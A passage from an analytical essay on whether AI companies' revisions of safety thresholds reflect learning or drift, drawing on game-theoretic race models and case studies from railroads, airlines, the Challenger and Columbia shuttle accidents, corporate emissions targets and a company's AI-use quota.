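March's argument works best where action soon shows what the goal should have been. This is often true of choosing how to measure an ability, but much less true of deciding how much risk to accept, since a company can take a 2% chance of disaster many times before it learns anything from the outcome. Also, although a company may well discover what it wants by launching models, a threshold is supposed to protect people outside the company, who don't get to revise their preferences about the risk along the way.

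Bell and colleagues take something of a middle position. They think orderly preferences don't really exist, but can be useful to construct as a guide to behaviour. A threshold could be useful in the same way without being final. Whether a revision improves it then depends on how and why the company made the change.

### Telling learning from drift

Drift here means a threshold moves towards whatever the company already does or finds convenient, without new evidence that the danger is smaller. Outsiders can rarely prove drift, but they can ask five questions about any revision.

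| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| When did the company make the change? | Before it could foresee the result | Once it knew or expected an awkward result |
| What reason did it give? | New evidence about danger | Cost, delay or rivals |
| Which way did the rule move? | Both ways over a series of revisions | Nearly always looser |
| Who approved it? | People with no stake in the launch | The people who want to launch |
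| Does the company still report the old standard? | Yes, beside the new one | No |

The date of the formal test can be a misleading guide to timing, because engineers usually have a fair idea of a model's abilities before then. A company that makes a change two weeks before the test may already know how the test will go. A change made after the test can still be honest if the company learned that the test was no good.

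A company that loosens a threshold because safeguards proved more expensive than it expected has decided to accept more danger. The decision may be defensible, but the company should acknowledge it. A fact the company already knew when it adopted the old threshold can't explain why it has now changed its mind.

Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This suggests drift, but with two caveats. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as strengthening, that share falls to just under half. And a company that deliberately wrote a cautious first draft would loosen it later even if it were learning properly.

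Zhu's findings on disclosure are harder to explain as learning. A change counted as silent if a reader of the company's own account couldn't tell that the specific commitment had changed in that direction. By that standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. If the writers had merely overlooked details, as people in large specialised organisations do, they would have had no obvious reason to overlook weakenings more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. The coding is also limited because language models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

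The easiest way for a company to show good faith is to keep reporting the old standard. In the moving-limit example, a company that printed the original 1% beside each new figure would show its readers the whole increase. In Zhu's words, an outside auditor who has only the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly argues that without changelogs, outsiders find it difficult to tell adaptation from weakening, particularly when a change comes close to a major launch.

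A single revision can pass these tests in one part and fail them in another. Plover's testers already knew the result when they asked for a larger trial and for the threshold to be raised from double the success rate to triple. The larger trial doesn't favour either answer, but nothing in the result suggests that a model is safe if it only doubles the success rate. Plover would have needed 18 successes instead of 12 to reach the tripled threshold, and its maker would have had much less reason to treat the threshold as crossed. The company could adopt the larger trial now and leave the threshold at double until it has evidence about the danger itself.

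## Theory: how competition changes the level of safety a company chooses

Under the Cyert and March rule, rivals who spend less on safety lower a company's safety target, but they don't react to what the company does, whereas in models of races they do. Most race models also assume that a company knows exactly what it wants and how much a given amount of safety will slow it down, so they show how far competition alone can lower safety when the company's goals don't change.

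### A race with one winner

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever level of safety the losers chose.

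A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It gains nothing by overtaking if

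s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and e = 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The leader can't choose 0.9 because the runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.7. With e = 0.5, that is worth more to the runner-up than the 0.45 it would get by staying behind. The leader would lower its safety to get back in front, and the two would keep lowering their safety levels in turn until the leader reached 0.4. The runner-up would stop there, because it would have to go below 0.2 to win and it already gets 0.2 from staying behind. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could have been completely safe.

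The leading company lowers its level of safety merely because a rival is close. OpenAI's adjustment clause, by contrast, applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also takes on an extra risk of ε whenever it wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

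The formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ = 1, so that capability and safety vary over equally wide ranges.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |

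Adding teams raises the risk in every row, but it can lower it when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Surprisingly, the outcome is safest in every case when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that it has a close rival, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

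Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study another method, a pledge by every company to donate much of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as winning the money, losing is half as bad. Enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.5, and with a lead of 0.2 the winner's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Teams that care less about the causes get a smaller benefit. The pledge also has to be believable, and a company that wins such a prize might be powerful enough to avoid paying.

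### Developers who copy whoever is winning

The teams in Armstrong's model calculate perfectly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who tend to imitate others who are doing better, which is closer to the limited rationality that Simon described. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some take precautions at first and then copy their rival's last move. Developers who skip precautions work v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

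Suppose the final prize is near and so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but they get it v times as fast and only with probability 1 − p. So when 1 > v(1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 − 1/v, everyone is better off if all developers are safe.

But safety may not spread even then, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a safe developer meets one rival of each kind, it collects half a prize in total. Against the same two rivals, an unsafe developer collects one and a half prizes, multiplied by v(1 − p). The safe developer collects more only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

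If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. At a setback risk of 60%, developers get 0.5 each if all are safe and 0.3 each if all are unsafe. But in the mixed comparison, the unsafe developer gets 0.9 and the safe one 0.5, so others copy the unsafe developer until everyone is worse off. Han and colleagues call the range between the limits the dilemma zone. It grows with the number of teams because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

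Below 33%, they think regulators should not intervene, because the benefits of speed outweigh the harms. That conclusion is based on the developers' own payoffs, so the limit would have to be lower if a disaster also hurt people outside the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on 338 people. Pairs of players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more. Unsafe moves increased a private risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

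An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, which fits the copying strategy in the model. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, as March and Shapira would expect of managers focusing on a missed target. But the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the paper's title overstates it.

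### Buying speed and buying safety

Real companies don't choose a safety level directly. They buy computing power and divide it up. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer spends an amount X_p on performance and X_s on safety, which produce

performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ).

A and B are constants, and α and β measure the returns to extra compute. Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The number θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When θ is high, developers face a large "safety tax", which is the performance lost by making a system safe.

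If the company in the earlier example keeps its safety share at 10% while its total compute triples, X_p and X_s both triple, so the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 3^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by about a quarter. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about a third. Keeping a promise to devote 10% of compute to safety could therefore raise or lower the odds, and nobody currently knows which value of θ is closer to the truth.

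Jensen and colleagues find that, with two identical developers, raising the price of compute increases safety if θ is greater than α/β and reduces it if θ is smaller. Giving one developer very cheap compute makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. Smaller subsidies can reduce overall safety, and often do when they go to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals.

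*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of rivals affects firms that divide scarce resources between safety and reaching artificial general intelligence first. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

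Extra resources speed up development in every case, but they reduce the danger only when there are few firms. If this model is right, the kind of slack Cyert and March described will help safety teams much less in a crowded industry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs using illustrative numbers. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% of compute to 25% lowers that chance to about 54%. A common limit on the share of compute used for research on stronger models lowers it to about 4% and stretches the 18 months to 69. In this model, limiting speed reduces the risk far more than setting a target for safety compute.

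The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether real competition is that strong. It also doesn't address who should give up the compute for extra safety work, which is the subject of a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

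These two models differ on how much a single company can achieve by being cautious. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down as well. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partway, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. Under both results, a company that wants to be careful has a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

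### When rivals can watch each other and respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing", or slowing capabilities development so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily. At every moment each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced firm exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that never exceeded it would in effect be following a release threshold that rises with safety research.

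A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant rate, λ. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, then, starting from the threshold,

pacing together forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)),

racing together forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

The firms can keep pacing together when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that, either one would do better by racing. When λ is above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for both firms to race all the time, because a firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down. Between the two limits, firms may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. For example, the limits are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

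Two firms in the middle range can get stuck in a race that neither wants. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too, a small difference but enough to keep it racing. Faster safety research helps because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two limits of the middle range to 0.1 and 0.2.

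Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, the rival can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if the delay before a firm sees its rival's progress is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

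This contradicts Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous. Armstrong's teams move only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep moving, so each can punish the other for speeding up, but only if it notices. Their model seems more realistic for AI companies, which release several systems a year and have many chances to respond. But if the companies come to believe that one particular system will decide the race, Armstrong's model fits better, and openness about how close they are could make things worse.

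*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a single firm with no rivals. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success than society does or suffer less from harm. Both learn about the technology by scaling it up, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period based on what the regulator has learned by then.

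The speed limit is also the only rule giving this protection that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. It therefore avoids the problem that Kydland and Prescott found with promises. The cap moves only in response to evidence about the technology, so it doesn't drift. The result depends on a regulator who weighs the harm to everyone, so it doesn't carry over to a company that sets its own cap and stands to lose customers by keeping to it.

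### The race to the top

Competition can also raise safety. Engineers may prefer to work for the safer company, customers may pay more for its models, and regulators may turn its practices into a legal minimum that its rivals must meet. People who expect these rewards to outweigh the advantage of speed call the result a race to the top.

Han and colleagues' model includes a version of this for customers. In each round, the public may discover a developer's unsafe practices, in which case nobody uses its product and a safe rival gets the whole market. In their example, the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and developers share the market in proportion to their speed, with unsafe ones working 1.5 times as fast. The payoffs per round, excluding setbacks and the final prize, are:

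| Chance of exposure | Rival | Payoff if safe | Payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Safe | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 10% | Unsafe | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| 60% | Safe | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 60% | Unsafe | 2.04 | 1.28 |

Whatever its rival does, a company does better by cutting corners if the chance of exposure is 10%, and by being safe once the chance reaches about 58%. A large enough prize for finishing first would cancel this effect, because it would outweigh a few rounds of lost sales. A race to the top on safety therefore requires that outsiders can recognise unsafe practices and that companies care about this year's customers at least as much as about finishing first.

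The effect of competition on safety also depends on whether the customer is the person in danger. Jensen and colleagues note that the safety tax may be small or absent in markets that reward only systems that are both capable and safe, such as the market for self-driving cars. Passengers benefit directly from a car that doesn't crash. But a law firm that pays for an AI model gets no direct benefit from a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to build a weapon, and the filter may block some of the firm's own work. Customers are therefore likely to reward reliability and data protection long before they reward protection against catastrophes, so competition could push a company to raise the first kind of safety and lower the second.

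None of these models includes staff, who could be a stronger force than customers in a close race, because a company that loses its best researchers to a safer rival also loses speed. Regulators can help by making unsafe practices easier to expose, or by applying the leader's standard to everyone, which removes the advantage of falling short of it. Without such pressure, a race to the bottom is more likely when one winner takes most of the prize, the leaders are numerous and close together, and safety is expensive and hard for outsiders to see.

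### Goals that stay fixed during the race

These models generally treat enmity, the value of winning and the cost of safety as fixed. When competition lowers a leader's safety from 1 to 0.4, the leader's preferences don't change, and it would return to 1 if its lead became large enough. Most of the models also assume that companies know how much safety they get for a given loss of speed. Jensen and colleagues let developers disagree about the cost of safety, but each developer is certain of its own estimate. A company that doesn't know the trade-off can't calculate D/e and will probably use a rule of thumb, such as roughly matching its rivals.

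Models of adaptive goals have the opposite gap, since they leave out racing. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), for example, a manager's aspiration level is a weighted average of past changes in performance. After several bad periods it can become negative, which means the manager accepts a further decline as good enough. A brief search turned up no model that combines racing with adaptive aspiration levels, though one may exist.

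A rough combination of the two suggests that the gap matters. Suppose that e = 0.5 and a company starts with a safety target of 1. Each period, its new target is 0.7 times the old target plus 0.3 times the safety it last achieved. Competition from a close rival holds the company's safety at 0.4 for three periods, and its target falls to 0.82, 0.69 and then 0.61. The rival then drops back, leaving the company with a lead of 0.5. The leader in Armstrong's model would return to complete safety at once. The company with the adaptive target aims for 0.61, achieves it and stays there, because its target stops changing once its safety matches it. An observer could distinguish the two by checking whether a company that loosened a threshold under pressure restores it once the pressure has gone.

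## Studies of other industries: what firms do when they miss a safety or environmental target

It can take years to see whether a company that loosens a threshold under pressure later restores it. Researchers studying other industries have had decades of accident records, more than a thousand expired public targets and, in a few cases, a firm's own planning figures.

### Direct tests of the update rule

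To test the Cyert and March rule, a researcher needs to know what target a firm set. Firms rarely reveal this, so most studies assume the firm was aiming for a figure calculated from past results and industry averages. Sinha and colleagues describe the few exceptions, whose findings differ on what most influences a new target. In the plans of a large bank's branches, the old target had the most influence. In an automaker's plans, the main influence depended on whether the firm had met its last target. Two studies of the magazine industry used the number of copies printed as the target, after executives at a few companies confirmed that this was fair.

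Sinha and colleagues analysed 1,457 yearly records from 336 firms in a business simulation. The simulation avoids the problem because each team of MBA students had to enter a sales target every year. To compare the four formulas, the researchers used the Akaike information criterion, a score for how well a formula fits the data after a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better.

| Formula | Score |
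|---|---|
| Separate levels for the firm's own past and the industry | 6,307 |
| Weighted average of past and industry | 6,324 |
| Cyert and March's original | 6,329 |
| Switching | 6,896 |

The original formula comes third, a little behind the weighted average. The switching formula, which implies that above-average companies keep raising their own standards, does far worse than the rest.

Sinha and colleagues also estimated the weights in the original formula instead of assuming that they were positive and added up to one. The weights added up to 0.78, and the weight on the old target was about −0.21. So of two teams with the same sales, the one with the higher old target tended to set the lower new one. This was probably because the simulation bankrupted firms that missed their target badly once or narrowly several times, which made an unrealistic target dangerous. If a law punished AI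 companies for missing their own thresholds, they might likewise promise less.

None of this is strong evidence that the teams were satisficing. The simulation gave them no results for individual rivals, so Sinha and colleagues measured the industry comparison by multiplying a firm's own last sales by the growth of the market. A rational manager might do the same calculation to forecast next year's sales. *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, which showed how easily maximisers can be mistaken for satisficers, objects that researchers have repeatedly confirmed the behavioural theory without testing it against rational choice. Comparing four versions of the behavioural theory with one another doesn't answer that objection. In that paper's simulations, tests that included both explanations produced fewer false findings of satisficing and missed fewer real cases.

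### Railroads: where a company looks for a remedy

A railroad can compare its accident rate, like its profits, with an aspiration level. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad whose accident rate was close to its aspiration level learned mostly from its own operations and accidents. The further the rate was from that level, the less the railroad gained from its own experience and the more from that of other railroads.

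This refines the idea that managers look for a remedy close to the failure. They seem to do so when the shortfall is small, but to look to other companies when it is large. An AI company would probably adjust a filter that fails slightly more often than it hoped. If the filter fails completely, the company might copy a rival's design, provided the rival has published enough to copy. The evidence is indirect because Baum and Dahlin inferred learning from accident costs and did not observe managers studying their own or other companies' accidents.

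*My Accident or Yours?*, a later chapter by Dahlin and Baum on the same industry, lists four ways for a company to learn from failures. It can analyse its own accidents, imitate how others responded to theirs, adopt the recommendations of an outside agency that investigated a particular accident, or follow new regulations prompted by such an agency's work on accidents across the industry. AI companies can already use the first two. The other two need a public investigator with access to every company's accidents, which railroads have had for a long time and AI companies mostly lack.

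### Airlines: when safety and profit conflict

The railroad study covers a single goal, so it can't show which goal firms put first when two conflict. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied a decision in which safety and profit conflict. After an accident, an airline can sell aircraft and replace them with models it considers more reliable, but it usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium. They combined records of passenger fleets worldwide with records of accidents that destroyed an aircraft or left it permanently unfit to fly.

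According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, the less profitable airlines reacted more. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Gaba and Greve attribute this to managers prioritizing whichever goal seems more important for the firm's survival.

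Poor profits made safety more urgent for the airlines. If companies attended to their goals in turn, starting with profit, the unprofitable airlines should have neglected safety. The result doesn't show that the airlines were following aspiration levels, though, because a rational airline with little money to cover lost bookings would also react more strongly to an accident.

INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* adds that safety records tend to get worse when margins are low, so the finding does not show that poor airlines are safer. Greve suggests that senior managers buy safer aircraft because they know what an accident would do to the company, while people below them cut costs in ways that make flying slightly more dangerous. The senior managers may suspect this and buy the aircraft to compensate. An AI company's leaders could similarly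 approve an expensive new safeguard while a team under pressure to launch shortens the tests, and a press release would mention only the safeguard.

In a study that Brigham Young University announced, Peter Madsen examined accidents at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. The risk was highest when an airline's financial results were very close to its target. For every 10% that results differed from the target, in either direction, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. If that effect compounds, an airline 30% away from its target would have about a fifth fewer accidents than one exactly on it. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

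The pattern partly fits March and Shapira's theory, which predicts that managers slightly behind a target will take risks. But the theory doesn't clearly predict that an airline slightly above its profit target would be more dangerous than one far above it. Perhaps managers at the airlines slightly above target were saving money to stay above it. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously cuts safety spending to meet a profit target, and he couldn't tell from his data what the managers were thinking.

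Madsen also thinks that earlier studies contradicted one another because they looked for a straight-line relationship between profit and safety. If his finding applied to AI companies, the most dangerous time would be when a company has almost matched a rival or almost met a revenue goal, not when it is clearly losing. Checking this would require knowing the company's internal targets, which are usually secret.

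### The Challenger launch and the normalisation of deviance

NASA had a rule for its space shuttle that closely resembled a release threshold. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and from December 1982 NASA classed them as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In mid-1985, a flight returned with damage to a secondary ring, which meant the primary one had failed. The manager of the booster project then placed a constraint on all later launches but regularly waived it, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

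The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at lift-off. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls that she expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. But she found from records in the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had followed it consistently.

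Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, a process in which people come to treat as normal a result that their own standards once counted as a warning. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how it worked at NASA. Each time a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers studied the damage, concluded that it was safe to fly again, and passed that conclusion up to their superiors. It then became the starting point for the next assessment. NASA's limit moved much as it did at the invented company that allowed each release a tenth more risk than the last, except that nobody at NASA decided to raise it.

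Each step looked reasonable to the engineers given the evidence they saw. A damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, so they thought they had fixed the problem. When damage exceeded what they had accepted before, the circumstances were so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Ordinary damage became so frequent that it seemed to show the joint was behaving as predicted.

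Part of this was learning, because the shuttle's safe returns were real evidence, but that evidence was weak. The shuttle had completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. It would have had about a 38% chance of doing so even if every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of destruction.

In Vaughan's account, NASA managers always stopped flights to repair a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. They would not delay the schedule for a full analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. Whether safety or the schedule came first therefore depended on how obvious the danger was. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI abilities is also ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests, so a company could sincerely promise to stop for any clear danger and rarely have to do so.

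After the accident, the Commission asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office. But according to Vaughan, each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and were paid from the budgets of the activities they were supposed to check. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined some of the other reforms. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return and killed seven more people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) acknowledged that foam may have come off on every mission. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager told reporters that "we were comfortable with" the foam loss.

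Because Vaughan studied a disaster, her work is better evidence of how a limit can move without anyone breaking a rule than of how often this ends in an accident. Parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and NASA accepted most of these anomalies without any harm. The Columbia accident makes her explanation more convincing, but it isn't a fully independent test, because she worked on the investigation that reached the same conclusion.

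### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

People inside NASA knew about the damaged O-rings. Public targets are supposed to add outsiders who will complain if a company falls short. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020 but did not mention it in that year's financial statements. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

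*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020, using the firms' own reports to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. The paper counted a target as having disappeared if the firm had disclosed no outcome by 2021.

| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms with media coverage of the outcome |
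|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Many of the missing targets were probably failures. Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for vanished targets on total emissions from the firms' own figures, and 63% of these firms would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 firms whose targets vanished, about 28% of firms would have missed their targets, more than three times the reported figure. In the energy industry, only two firms reported failure, while about 39% of targets disappeared. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

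Some firms dropped their targets for a better reason, which was to replace them with more ambitious ones for a later year. On average, the firms whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as fast as those that met theirs. But a firm that replaces a target can still report how it did against the old one.

Hardly anyone noticed when firms missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports for the 88 firms that missed, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged it. They found no significant change afterwards in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet announcing the targets had improved the firms' ratings and long-term media coverage. A firm could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face no measurable penalty for missing it, since reputation can only hold a company to a target if somebody checks whether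 it was met.

The three firms that got bad press, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure in their own reports. In the days around the coverage, shares in Kraft Heinz fell about 6% and shares in FedEx about 4%, relative to their expected returns. Two firms are too few to prove that the articles caused the falls. But if they did, investors punished firms for admitting a missed target and not for keeping quiet about one.

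Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon met their targets less often, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under such pressure, dropping a target may hurt a firm less than missing it. Another possible explanation is that firms elsewhere exaggerate their successes. In countries with a freer press, fewer firms missed their targets and fewer targets disappeared. California's AI law, which lets companies rewrite their frameworks, could similarly tempt them to drop a target rather than miss it.

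### Whether a carbon target changes what a firm does

A target that nobody enforces could still be useful if it makes a firm try harder. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, using targets certified by the Science Based Targets initiative, a nonprofit that checks whether a firm's goal is ambitious enough to fit the Paris climate agreement. They compared 377 firms that had adopted such a target with similar firms that hadn't, using data up to 2021.

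Sun and colleagues estimated that the targets lowered emissions by about 8.5% after allowing for firms' size, profit margin and environmental record, but this fell just short of statistical significance. The estimated reduction for the fifth year after adoption was about 52% and statistically significant, but it was based on only six firms. A different method of matching firms gave a significant reduction of about 9%. In some versions of the analysis, the firms with the lowest emissions in their industry improved more than the others.

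The results are compatible with a modest effect or none, particularly as most of the firms had adopted their targets only in 2020 or 2021. They show more clearly that large, profitable firms with good environmental records were more likely to adopt a target. Earlier research had also found that firms met many of these targets in the year they were approved. Anyone who simply compared firms with and without targets would therefore credit the targets with progress that had already happened. Similarly, if the AI companies with the strictest frameworks also have the best safeguards, the frameworks may have produced the safeguards, or careful companies may be more willing to write strict frameworks.

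### A company that halved its AI-use target

The emissions studies contain little evidence on what happens when a company openly lowers a target. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that did so. In March 2025 it gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant, but by the end of the month only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and fines for repeated ones. By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used it.

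Staff complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July head office lowered the target to 100 without looking at any data on how people were using the assistant.

| Among staff who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10% past the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or unrelated to work | 31% | 18% |

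Under both targets, people clustered at the required number. The share going well past the target rose from 5% to 25%, but part of that rise came from the change in target rather than from new enthusiasm. An employee who needs 120 queries a month for real work is well past a target of 100 but well short of a target of 200.

Gong and colleagues could separate the effect of the lower target from other changes because branches adopted it at different times. Head office had announced it in a memo that some of the 42 branches treated as binding and others as a suggestion. Nineteen switched in July, eight later, and fifteen were still enforcing the old target in December. Comparing branches in the same month, Gong and colleagues estimated that the lower target reduced usage by 28.7 queries per person per month, or 30%. About 90% of the lost queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The drop in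 useful queries, 2.7 a month, was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, although these figures came from only eight branches.

Lowering the target seems to have been an improvement, even though the company did it because staff found the old target inconvenient and didn't check the evidence. This looks like a textbook case of drift, but a bad reason for a revision doesn't prove that the revision is bad. The study can't show what the right target was, or whether introducing a target was a good idea, because every branch got the first one at the same time.

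The finding applies more readily to AI companies' input targets than to their release thresholds. If researchers met a 10% safety share by relabelling ordinary work as safety work, cutting the share to 8% might remove only relabelled work. But lowering a release threshold lets through models that the company would previously have held back.

### What carries over to AI companies

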